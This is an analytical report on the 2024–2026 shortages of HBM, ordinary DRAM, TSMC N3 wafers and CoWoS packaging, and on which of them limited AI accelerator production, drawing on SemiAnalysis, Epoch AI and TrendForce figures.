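| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11 billion Gb | 3% | 32% | 11% |
| 25% | 28 billion Gb | 7% | nearly 80% | 27% |
| 50% | 55 billion Gb | 14% | 160% | 53% |

Chiam and colleagues say that the 25 percent case frees bits equal to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand, but a bad year for phones would add much less than that to the HBM supply because the freed bits are ordinary memory. The same wafers would yield only a third as many bits of HBM, enough for about 27 percent of demand, or 20 percent at a ratio of four. Even this assumes that the memory companies have the extra tools to turn those wafers into HBM stacks. Server makers could use much of the capacity as it is, since a line that makes phone memory can make server memory with far less trouble.

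The scenarios also show how small the consumer market has become. If a 50 percent cut frees 55 billion Gb, then phones, PCs and other consumer devices account for about 111 billion Gb, or 28 percent of DRAM demand. This is consistent with a projection cited in *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, that data centres will consume roughly 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026.

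Chiam and colleagues expected phone sales to fall by 10 to 15 percent and thought this would make little difference. They also believed that the memory companies had planned for it. If so, the companies had already promised the freed wafers to other customers, and the fall would not add unexpected supply.

### Ordinary DRAM prices in 2026

Large buyers mostly pay contract prices, which they negotiate with the memory companies, often every quarter. The most widely quoted series of these prices comes from TrendForce and covers conventional DRAM, the firm's term for all DRAM except HBM.

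| Quarter | Change from the previous quarter | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | +45 to 50% | Result |
| Q1 2026 | +93 to 98% | Result |
| Q2 2026 | +58 to 63% | Forecast |
| Q3 2026 | +13 to 18% | Forecast |
| Q4 2026 | +10 to 15% | Forecast |

Evertiq (2026), an electronics news site that carries TrendForce's releases, reports the result for late 2025. TrendForce published its second-quarter forecast in *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) at the end of March, and repeated it on 1 June alongside the first-quarter result. *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) gives the third-quarter forecast. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest figure, for the fourth quarter.

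Compounding the quarterly price changes for 2026 gives a price 3.8 to 4.4 times that of late 2025. The true rise may be larger. *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that suppliers were signalling increases of around 30 percent for the third quarter, about twice TrendForce's forecast. In October, *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (Eastmoney, 2026) carried a TrendForce summary of other reports, with rises of about 80, 40 and 20 percent for the second, third and fourth quarters. Those figures would put the price at about six times its level a year earlier.

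Four to six times is about as precise as the evidence allows, and industry revenue doesn't narrow the range. Revenue includes HBM, which mostly sells at annual prices, so it can lag well behind the price of ordinary DRAM. In the first quarter, DRAM revenue rose by 81 percent while contract prices nearly doubled. Revenue rose by 59.5 percent in the second quarter on only modest growth in bits, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), and by 24.5 percent in the third.

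Analysts had expected prices to rise much less. In late January, the consensus forecast was for Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM to average 116 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, with increases of 78 percent for SK Hynix and 54 percent for Micron (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). The contract prices TrendForce tracks nearly doubled in the first quarter alone.

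Prices were still rising in December, though more slowly. According to Evertiq, TrendForce attributes the slowdown to long-term agreements with price ceilings, which cover nearly half of the volume customers buy, and to PC and phone makers being close to the most they can pay. Neither reason means that memory has become plentiful.

Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. If they meant total output of ordinary DRAM, HBM could hardly be the cause, because with a fixed number of wafers, HBM's share would have to rise from 22 percent to 45 percent to cut ordinary output by even 30 percent. TrendForce, meanwhile, expects bit shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. The sources may have meant the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts,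 but this is a guess.

### Phones and PCs

Phone makers faced some of the sharpest price increases. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, would cost at least 70 to 75 percent more in the second quarter than in the first. By October, phone makers had used up their cheaper stock and were building fewer phones, according to TrendForce research reported by 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. Phone memory stayed scarce even as phone production fell, because memory companies kept moving capacity to server memory.

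PC makers were in a similar position. 蘇 reports that laptops built with expensive memory were reaching the market in the fourth quarter and holding back sales. PC makers still kept buying memory because they expected even less supply in 2027, and some considered going back to GDDR6, an older graphics memory, to save money. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would leave the consumer market and wind down Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to improve supply to larger customers in faster-growing markets, according to Burch.

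### How much of the shortage HBM explains

Jishnu and Ansari give the usual explanation that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron diverted capacity to HBM, making ordinary DRAM scarce and raising its price. Another explanation, also supported by good evidence, is that cloud companies suddenly wanted far more ordinary DRAM for their servers after years in which the industry had built few new factories.

The timing favours demand for server memory, rather than HBM, as the main cause of the price rises. In October 2025 TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast for that quarter's price increase from 8 to 13 percent to 18 to 23 percent, because cloud companies were expanding their data centres and ordering more server memory. The actual increase was 45 to 50 percent. Memory companies plan HBM production well ahead and agree prices for a year at a time, so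 HBM is unlikely to have caused such a large surprise in one quarter. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* carries TrendForce's explanation that cloud companies deployed more AI servers than expected, built up stocks of DDR5 and began securing supplies for 2026 and 2027. Some memory companies then moved capacity back towards DDR5, which had become much more profitable. Extra orders for server memory modules from North American cloud companies were again the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026.

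HBM's share of wafers also changed too little in 2026 to explain the price rise by itself. If it had stayed at 18 percent instead of rising to 22, ordinary DRAM would have had 82 percent of wafers instead of 78, or about 5 percent more wafers. A shortfall of that size can raise prices a lot when buyers can't do without the product, but prices nearly doubled in the first quarter, before most of the shift.

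Demand for server memory is large enough to have had a bigger effect than HBM. Subtracting HBM and consumer devices from SemiAnalysis's total leaves about 250 billion Gb, most of it presumably for servers. A 10 percent increase in that demand would need as many wafers as a 24 percent increase in HBM output. Chiam and colleagues' reasons for such an increase include cloud companies replacing old servers and AI workloads needing more ordinary processors alongside the accelerators.

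AI servers also hold a lot of ordinary DRAM. Each Vera processor in Nvidia's Rubin racks has 1,536 GB of it, three times as much as its predecessor, Grace. One Vera serves two Rubin GPUs, which together have 576 GB of HBM. At three times the wafers per gigabyte, that HBM takes as many wafers as 1,728 GB of ordinary DRAM. So the ordinary memory in these racks needs nearly as much wafer capacity as the HBM, assuming Vera's low-power memory is about as dense as DDR5. Much of what people blame on HBM is better attributed to AI data centres as a whole.

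The industry entered the boom with little spare capacity, partly because of the last bust. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* (2025) reports that memory inventories reached 31 weeks in early 2023. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says the major makers cut output of conventional DRAM from 2024 to avoid another glut. The market research firm IDC (2026) still lists deliberate restraint by the makers as a cause of the shortage, after AI demand. Better technology could no longer make up the difference. Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM density only about doubled over the past decade, compared with roughly a hundredfold per decade when progress was fastest.

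But the lack of factories and the growth of HBM are partly the same problem, because companies gave HBM priority for much of the capacity they added. SK Hynix planned to use its new M15X plant mainly for HBM, and Micron was converting part of a plant in Taiwan to advanced packaging, according to an October 2025 report relayed by TrendForce.

Buyers may also have worsened the shortage by hoarding. Burch reports that DRAM inventories fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. She estimates that OpenAI needs less than 30 percent of the memory wafers it arranged to buy from Samsung and SK Hynix, and suggests that the company might be trying to keep memory out of devices that could run AI models locally. The evidence for that motive is thin. Her estimate assumes purchases of 900,000 wafers a month, a rate she doesn't expect before about 2029. Panic buying is more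 believable, since Patel and colleagues describe customers placing double and triple orders during the pandemic shortage.

A reasonable reading is that server demand set off the price rise, and that HBM had already used up much of the capacity that could have met it. Without any HBM, the same wafers would have yielded 28 percent more ordinary DRAM in late 2026, probably enough to prevent most of the shortage. (A world without HBM would also have far fewer AI servers, so this isn't a fair test of what HBM did by itself.)

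TrendForce forecasts that HBM's share of DRAM wafers will rise from 22 to 30 percent in 2027. Total DRAM wafer starts would have to grow by more than 11 percent to avoid reducing the number left for ordinary DRAM. If they grew by 7 percent, ordinary DRAM would lose about 4 percent of its wafers.

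## How processor wafers and HBM together cap the number of chips

An AI accelerator needs processor dies as well as HBM, and in 2026 nearly all new designs relied on the same family of TSMC production lines for those dies. The number of accelerators the industry can finish therefore depends on the supply of both components and on the packaging that joins them.

### The shortage of N3 wafers

TSMC began selling chips from its N3 family in 2023. According to Chiam and colleagues, the first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. N3E, which needs far fewer passes through the most advanced lithography machines, attracted more customers, at first mostly makers of phone and PC chips. Apple used N3 for its A17 to A19 phone processors and its M3 to M5 Mac chips, Qualcomm for the Snapdragon 8 Elite, and Intel for two families of PC processors.

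The AI companies then arrived almost together.

| Designer | Accelerator | Process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Rubin | N3, after the older 4NP for Blackwell |
| Google | TPU v7, then v8 | N3E for v7; v8 stays in the N3 family |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3P |
| AMD | MI350X, then MI400 | N3 for MI350X; N3 and N2 dies combined in MI400 |
| Meta | MTIA | N3, in much smaller numbers |

Other chips in an AI data centre also use N3. Nvidia uses N3P for all the silicon in its Vera processor. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains that Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 Rubins that behave as a single accelerator. The NVLink 6 switches that connect them are N3 chips, as are the newest network switches. Rubin also introduces 3-nanometre signal processors for the optical links between racks.

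SemiAnalysis projects that AI chips will take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026, with most of the rest going to phones and PCs, and that AI's share will rise to 86 percent in 2027. Some of that shift would happen even without a shortage, because phone makers had already planned to move to N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre family.

Chiam and colleagues also expected N3 utilization to exceed 100 percent in the second half of 2026. Utilization can exceed 100 percent because a factory's rated capacity assumes that it performs every step on each wafer. TSMC was moving some steps to other factories, which let the N3 lines start more wafers than their rating. It could not add many more tools because it had no cleanroom space for them. Although the AI boom began in late 2022, TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

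TSMC's executives also called the company's wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI in January 2026, according to the summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In April, chief executive C.C. Wei said TSMC would open three more N3 plants, although it usually stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches the planned size (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By October it had added a fourth, 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*.

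| New N3 plant | Start of volume production, as of April | As of October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second plant | 2028 | 2028 |
| Tainan, a further plant | Not yet announced | First half of 2028 |

None of these plants could add wafers in 2026, so all of that year's growth had to come from converting 5-nanometre tools, borrowing capacity from other nodes and running the existing lines harder.

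Those measures helped considerably. N3 supplied 25 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter, 30 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third, while total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up a steady share of total revenue, N3 revenue grew by about 70 percent in two quarters. Higher prices may account for some of the increase, but N3 output clearly grew even while capacity was "fully used".

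Demand grew as well. On TSMC's July earnings call, an analyst said investors assumed that demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to $60–64 billion, from $52–56 billion in January. In October Wei said the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC was expanding (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高*).

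Wei's customers have a reason to ask for more chips than they need. He joked in July that each customer tells him the truth, but that their combined demand isn't true. TSMC therefore sends people to check that data centres are being built, so that its chips don't end up in storage. These checks make the reported gap more credible, but TSMC hasn't published a measurement of it.

It is harder to tell how much packaging limits chip output. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing. On the same day, Ben Bajarin (2026) forecast in *Masters of the Supply Chain*, written for the consultancy Creative Strategies, that CoWoS supply would fall 25 to 30 percent short through 2027. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth", and welcomed competitors who could take some of the work. He added that testing machines were also short. These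 views are compatible if the packaging shortage eased in early 2026 and then worsened as N3 output rose, but nobody has published the monthly figures that would show this.

### The smallest of three limits

A given model of accelerator has a fixed recipe. A Rubin needs two processor dies, eight HBM stacks and one package, and a spare processor die can't replace a missing stack. The number of finished chips is therefore the smallest of three quantities:

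- processor wafers ÷ processor wafers per chip
- HBM ÷ HBM per chip
- packaging capacity ÷ packaging capacity per chip

An input is a binding constraint, or bottleneck, if having more of it would raise output with everything else unchanged.

In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated that filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. The table below applies his figures to hypothetical supplies of N3 and DRAM wafers, assuming 5-nanometre wafers and packaging are plentiful.

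| N3 wafers | DRAM wafers | N3 is enough for | DRAM is enough for | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 550,000 | 1.5 million | 10 GW | 8.8 GW | 8.8 GW |
| 605,000 | 1.5 million | 11 GW | 8.8 GW | 8.8 GW |
| 550,000 | 1.7 million | 10 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 550,000 | 1.9 million | 10 GW | 11.2 GW | 10 GW |
| 605,000 | 1.9 million | 11 GW | 11.2 GW | 11 GW |

Another 55,000 N3 wafers add a gigawatt of AI chips if 1.9 million DRAM wafers are available, because N3 is then the bottleneck. With only 1.5 million DRAM wafers, memory is the bottleneck, and the extra N3 wafers yield only spare processor dies with no HBM to pair with them.

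In the middle row, N3 and DRAM supply are exactly tied. More of either alone would not raise output, so by the definition above neither is a binding constraint, but losing some of either would cut output. To make more chips, the industry has to expand both supplies together.

The amounts per chip can also change. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia put 50 percent more HBM in Blackwell Ultra and Rubin than in Blackwell, so HBM that would have supplied 300 Blackwells supplies only 200 Rubins. Memory can therefore become the bottleneck even while HBM output is rising, if memory per chip rises faster. Stacks that are too slow for Rubin also don't add to its supply, and Chiam and colleagues wrote that memory companies struggled to reach Nvidia's target speed for HBM4 at acceptable yields.

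Memory uses far more silicon than the processor. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni said memory is around 90 percent of the silicon in a package with two GPU dies, or roughly eight times the area of those dies (Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026)). Eight times the area of Rubin's two dies is about 12,800 mm², consistent with the total on the Micron slide that ServeTheHome recorded.

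Identifying the bottleneck requires comparing the supply of each input with the amount that accelerators need. The 90 percent figure isn't enough, because the industry also processes many more DRAM wafers than N3 wafers, and most DRAM wafers go into other products. By the estimates given earlier, Samsung alone has capacity for about 680,000 DRAM wafers a month, nearly four times TSMC's year-end target for N3.

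### What a "second bottleneck" can mean

People who call memory a second bottleneck may mean any of three things:

- **Binding at the same time.** N3 and HBM both hold back production now, so more of either would lead to more accelerators somewhere in the industry.
- **Next to bind.** N3 holds back production now, and HBM would take over soon after N3 supply improved.
- **Scarce and expensive.** HBM is hard to buy and costs a lot, but accelerator makers have enough for every processor die they can get.

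The effect of investing in a new HBM line depends on whether HBM is limiting chip production. If processor wafers and HBM both limit production, the new line raises output at once. If HBM would become the limit only after N3 capacity expands, the line raises output only after that expansion. If HBM is scarce and expensive but doesn't limit production, the line lowers prices or returns DRAM wafers to server memory, without adding any accelerators.

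Chiam and colleagues' article mostly supports the view that HBM was the next input to limit production. They call memory the "next" constraint, and in their packaging section they call front-end capacity, which they have been discussing in terms of the N3 lines, "the dominant bottleneck." Their introduction does suggest that both inputs were limiting production, since there they blame a lack of both logic and memory factory capacity. But the later sections, which discuss the two inputs separately and in more detail, should carry more weight.

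HBM's high price doesn't show whether HBM or N3 is the tighter limit on chip production. Memory companies can use the same wafers for server memory such as DDR5, so they will make HBM only if it pays about as well. By early 2026, the profit margin on DDR5 had matched or even passed the margin on HBM under existing contracts, and Chiam and colleagues concluded that customers would have to pay more to get extra HBM. Even if every accelerator maker already had enough HBM, its price would still have to match what server companies were offering for the wafers. Wei said in July that TSMC does not suddenly multiply its prices, since its customers could not survive it, so N3 can be the tighter limit even if its price rises less than HBM's.

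### How both can bind at once

N3 wafers and HBM can both limit chip production at the same time because several companies make accelerators, each with its own wafer allocation and memory contracts. If the whole industry made one chip from one pool of parts, both could be limiting only if their supplies matched exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. Suppose instead that company A has enough N3 for 100 chips but enough HBM for only 80, so HBM limits its output, while company B has enough HBM for 80 chips but is limited to 60 by its N3 supply.

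| | N3 is enough for | HBM is enough for | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Company B | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 160 | 140 |

A is short of HBM and B is short of N3 wafers, so both inputs are bottlenecks. An analyst who saw only the totals would think the two inputs were perfectly balanced and expect 160 chips instead of 140.

The companies can't easily fix this by trading wafers or memory with each other. Nvidia can't use a wafer once TSMC has printed Google's TPU design on it. HBM is a little easier to trade, but customers want different speeds and stack heights, and each customer must approve a supplier's product before using it.

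Google seems to have been in B's position. According to Patel, it asked TSMC for more wafers in late 2025, after demand for its AI products jumped, and learned it might get 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. Google then had to buy GPUs for data centres it would have preferred to fill with TPUs. Nvidia had ordered earlier, under contracts it could not cancel, and was negotiating three-year deals with the memory companies.

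Patel also thinks TSMC would rather allocate wafers to ordinary processors than to accelerators, because it expects demand for ordinary processors to be steadier. Amazon, for example, would get N3 wafers more easily for its Graviton processor than for Trainium. Wei denied in April that TSMC plays favourites. Patel says he pieced together his account of Google from wafer orders and data-centre contracts, so the details may be wrong. But it is unlikely that every company ended up with N3 wafers and HBM in exactly the right proportions.

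Different shortages can also limit different chips from the same company. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. Blackwell's processor dies are made on 4NP, part of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, so a shortage of HBM could limit Blackwell directly, while a shortage of N3 could limit it only indirectly, if 5-nanometre lines were converted to N3. Rubin needs both N3 and fast HBM4. For much of 2026, Nvidia could therefore have been short of N3 for Rubin and of memory for Blackwell.

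The bottleneck can also shift between processor wafers and HBM during the year. An N3 wafer takes months to process, so TSMC must start it long before anyone knows exactly how many good HBM stacks will be ready. S&P Global reports that Micron began shipping HBM4 for Rubin in March 2026. If early HBM4 yields are low, finished processor dies pile up. When yields improve, the extra HBM can be used with the stockpiled dies, and once those run out, N3 becomes the limit. The annual totals would show the two supplies roughly matched, even though each had limited production in some quarter.

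Suppliers also plan their output to match one another's. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC sets its CoWoS capacity with N3 in mind, because packaging lines are useless without processor dies to package. Patel says that before TSMC allocates wafers, it asks the memory companies which customers have secured memory. The memory companies agree on volumes well in advance. By the end of 2025, Micron had allocated all the HBM it would make in 2026. If each supplier aims for the output it expects the others to allow, the limits set by processor wafers, packaging and HBM will end up close together.

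This makes the original bottleneck hard to identify afterwards. Suppose there is enough N3 capacity for ten million chips, and the memory companies, knowing this, plan enough HBM for ten million. A small increase in either input alone would then not raise production. But the memory companies might have made more HBM if they had expected more processor dies. In that case N3 was the real limit, even though adding a few wafers would not reveal it. The figures would be the same if TSMC had planned around a shortage of HBM.

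Processors and HBM share some factory space. In April, Wei listed HBM base dies among the products that use N3. SK Hynix's base die for HBM4 uses a much older TSMC process, so he presumably meant custom products or later generations. As more HBM uses N3 base dies, processors and memory may compete for the same N3 wafers.

### What TSMC could make from smartphone wafers

Chiam and colleagues worked through an example in which TSMC moves N3 wafers from phones to accelerators. They put phone makers' N3 wafer starts in 2026 at 437,000.

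| Share moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubins | Or extra TPU v7s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | about 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million |

They describe the 25 percent case as extreme. The Decoder reported only that case, and left out the description.

By Patel's recipe, 109,000 N3 wafers would make about two gigawatts of Rubins, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts of AI capacity he expected the United States to add in 2026. The transfer would increase the N3 supply for AI by at most about 17 percent, because phones can use no more than the roughly 40 percent of N3 output that AI doesn't. Total output must therefore be at least 1.1 million wafers, and AI's share at least 650,000.

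The extra Rubins would need memory:

0.7 million × 288 GB × 8 = 1.6 billion gigabits

That is nearly 5 percent of SemiAnalysis's figure for HBM demand in 2026. The memory companies had already sold their HBM for the year, so Nvidia would have to take this amount from another customer or persuade the companies to make more.

Packaging would have to grow by a similar proportion. According to 张, TSMC now mass-produces packages five times as large as the biggest die a lithography machine can print. If each Rubin needs a package of about that size, a 300 mm wafer holds around 12, and 0.7 million Rubins need about 58,000 CoWoS wafers. Bajarin estimates that Nvidia secured 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of total output, so the extra 58,000 would be 4 to 5 percent of the total.

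In theory, a fall in phone sales could provide the memory as well as the N3 wafers. The 25 percent fall in consumer shipments discussed earlier would free enough DRAM wafers for more than five times the HBM that the extra Rubins need, if the memory companies had the tools to convert those wafers to HBM and had not promised them to other customers.

Patel expected cuts in phone production to fall on cheap and mid-range models, where memory is a larger part of the cost, and his analysts saw Xiaomi and Oppo halving their volumes in that part of the market. N3 chips go into expensive phones, which Wei said in April were still selling better than the rest. A slump in phone sales would therefore free many memory wafers but relatively few N3 wafers. TSMC gets more N3 capacity back when Apple and others move their best phones to N2.

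A more basic puzzle is that the example implies 0.7 million Rubins from 109,000 N3 wafers, or about 6.4 per wafer. The earlier estimate, based on die size, was 19 per wafer at a 65 percent yield, and it would be 30 if every die worked.

Rounding can't explain the difference. In the 25 percent case, "0.7 million" could mean 0.65 to 0.75 million, which gives 5.9 to 6.9 Rubins per wafer. A misprint is also unlikely, because Patel's recipe gives a similar number. Two gigawatts shared among 0.7 million Rubins is 2.8 kilowatts each, a believable figure for a large GPU with its share of processors, networking and cooling. At 19 Rubins per wafer, each Rubin would have less than one kilowatt, which is too little.

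The recipe's DRAM figure allows another rough check. With the illustrative HBM yields used earlier, one DRAM wafer holds enough HBM for about three Rubins. If all 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt go into HBM, they supply about 540,000 Rubins, or ten for each of the 55,000 N3 wafers. If they must also cover the ordinary memory attached to the Vera processors, they supply about 290,000, or five per N3 wafer. Both ratios are well below 19. Because the article and the recipe both come from SemiAnalysis, these checks show only that the firm's numbers are consistent with each other.

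The most likely explanation is that SemiAnalysis counts all the N3 silicon that goes with a Rubin, including half a Vera processor and a share of the switches and network chips. At a 65 percent yield, a wafer gives 39 good full-size dies, or about six for each of the 6.4 Rubins. The GPU uses two of those, so the other chips would have to use as much N3 as four more dies, which is a lot. At a 50 percent yield, the lowest in Epoch AI's range for advanced processes, they would need only as much as 2.7 dies, which is still high but easier to believe.

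Another possibility is that SemiAnalysis counted only the chips TSMC could finish by the end of 2026, leaving out wafers started late in the year. But Patel's recipe has no deadline and still gives about six. Chiam and colleagues give no breakdown, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

The number of Rubins TSMC can make from its wafers affects how soon memory would become the limit. If TSMC used all 109,000 wafers for GPU dies and got enough dies for 19 Rubins from each, it could supply 2.1 million Rubins. Those would need 4.8 billion gigabits of HBM, or about 14 percent of the year's demand instead of 5 percent.

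## Which shortage held back production

The best public evidence for 2025 suggests that HBM was the input that limited AI chip production. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Customers clearly wanted more accelerators than the industry could build, but it is hard to tell whether the shortage of N3 wafers or of HBM limited output more.

### What would show that an input was the limit

The most direct evidence would be a stockpile of unused parts, either processor dies waiting for HBM or HBM stacks waiting for dies. Outsiders rarely see this. Nvidia and AMD report their inventories in dollars, so Epoch AI has to estimate how much of the total is GPUs and how far along they are. Some waiting is also normal. Epoch AI gives the example of Blackwell dies that TSMC had finished by the end of the third quarter of 2025 but not yet joined to memory. An HBM shortage could explain that, but so could an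 ordinary queue for packaging.

Payments for extra supply are easier to observe. A company that is short of HBM may prepay for it, sign a contract that obliges it to pay whether or not it takes delivery, or offer to fund a new production line. These cost money, so they are better evidence than complaints. But a new line takes years to build, so an offer to fund one mostly shows what the buyer expects to be short of later.

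A product that shipped late or in small numbers because one part was missing would also be strong evidence, as long as the explanation came from someone other than that part's seller. TSMC's executives call wafers the main bottleneck, and Micron's say memory is scarce. Both may be right, but each company is describing the supply of its own product.

Price is the least useful test for 2026, because Micron had agreed the price and volume of all its 2026 HBM by December 2025, before most of the rise in DDR5 prices, according to AllMind AI's *Q1 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. The price of HBM for 2026 therefore couldn't change much in response to a shortage that year, however severe. In a free market, a designer with idle processor dies would pay almost the full value of a finished accelerator for the missing HBM, so a shortage should have made HBM far more profitable than server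 memory. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, confirmed in March 2026 that the company earned higher margins on its other products than on HBM, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q2 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). Because the HBM prices were agreed so early, those margins are weak evidence that accelerator makers had enough HBM.

### Packaging, then memory, in 2024 and 2025

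Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of who used the processor wafers, packaging and HBM. Its explorer covers four US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI starts with estimates of how many chips of each type these companies produced, including chips still in inventory. It multiplies them by the parts each chip needs, allowing for yield, and compares the result with an estimate of world supply. It assumes that processor wafers were used 12 weeks before the chip was sold, and packaging and HBM eight weeks before.

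| Part | Late 2024 | Second half of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoWoS packaging | Nearly all | Roughly 80 to 85% |
| HBM | About 62% | Nearly all |
| Leading-edge processor wafers | About 11% across both years | About 11% across both years |

The table gives the four designers' combined share of world supply. In late 2024 and early 2025 they used almost all of TSMC's CoWoS output, and Epoch AI calls packaging the first major bottleneck. TSMC then added capacity, and by the end of 2025 the four were leaving 15 to 20 percent of the output to others.

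When packaging was tightest, about 38 percent of the HBM supply went somewhere other than the four designers. This is consistent with a packaging bottleneck, which should leave HBM to spare, but Chinese companies were also buying up HBM before new US export controls, which weakens the evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 for about $1.4 billion. The low price, about $200 a stack, suggests this was older memory that Nvidia's newest GPUs couldn't have used.

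The four designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept climbing. Part of the jump is not evidence of scarcity, because the controls that closed the Chinese market would have raised the US share even if US companies had bought no more than before. The controls also made the HBM that China would have bought available to US companies. The more important change was that each chip carried more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of HBM and its B300 has 288 GB, so one B300 needs slightly more HBM than two H200s.

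Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of the HBM supply rose from roughly 45 percent at the start of 2024 to over 75 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars rather than gigabytes, so Nvidia's share of the gigabytes was lower if it bought newer and more expensive memory than other customers did.

The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. If HBM made up 50 to 60 percent of the spending in 2024, the companies spent $31–33 billion on it in 2025, roughly nine-tenths of a market that Micron put at about $35 billion. This agrees with Epoch AI's separate statement that AI chips used over 90 percent of HBM production in 2025. The two figures aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI's supply estimate uses HBM market-size figures that could trace back to the same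 companies.

### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI runs its model 10,000 times with different plausible inputs and reports 90 percent intervals. It is fairly confident in its annual totals, which agree with those of several analysts, but less so in its quarterly ones. The quarterly totals assume an eight-week lag, and if the true lag for HBM were 12 weeks, about 30 percent of each quarter's use would belong in the quarter before. Epoch AI also had to spread annual supply figures over the quarters. Packaging probably did limit production before memory did, but the estimated date of the switch could easily be wrong by a quarter.

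The annual figures also support the claim that HBM was tighter than packaging in 2025. In about 5 percent of Epoch AI's runs, the four designers' use of HBM exceeded the total world supply, which is impossible. This almost never happened for CoWoS packaging, because its estimated use was further below supply.

Even a share of 100 percent wouldn't prove that HBM was the limit. Memory companies agree HBM volumes with customers in advance, so they would sell nearly all their HBM even if they had made everything customers ordered. Stronger evidence comes from Epoch AI, which describes all three suppliers as effectively sold out and cites reports that major customers offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, and even for the lithography machines to go in them.

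A dispute in April 2025 also showed how little spare HBM supply there was. Hanmi, a South Korean company, made nearly all the machines that SK Hynix used to bond HBM layers. Angry that SK Hynix had placed a large order with a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service teams from SK Hynix's factories. SemiAnalysis thought SK Hynix could keep shipping for only weeks or months without them, and that Samsung and Micron could not have filled the gap quickly. The teams returned after SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi. No accelerator maker lost its supply, but accelerator production evidently depended on one company's HBM.

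Epoch AI considers processor wafers a less severe constraint than HBM or CoWoS in these years, even though TSMC's lines were busy. The four designers had only 11 percent of the leading-edge wafers, so they could get more by outbidding phone and PC companies, while buyers of HBM or CoWoS had to wait for new capacity. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that TSMC sells to the highest bidder. Dylan Patel's account of Google's largely unsuccessful request for more wafers in late 2025 suggests that it does not.

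### Whether Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis disagree

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis ranked N3 first, memory second and packaging third, whereas Epoch AI ranked memory first and logic last. Most of the difference comes from the periods they cover, since Epoch AI's data stop at the end of 2025 and Chiam and colleagues were writing about 2026.

By then the main accelerator families were moving to N3, where they competed for a smaller pool of wafers. Epoch AI also expected logic to become a more serious bottleneck, partly because Rubin was moving to 3-nanometre production.

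The two firms' most quoted figures for logic also measure different things. Epoch AI's 11 percent is the share of all 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers that went into the four companies' accelerators. SemiAnalysis's figure of just under 60 percent for 2026 is the share of 3-nanometre wafers alone, and it includes the ordinary processors and network chips in AI data centres. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI's share of TSMC's wafers rose more than fivefold in a year.

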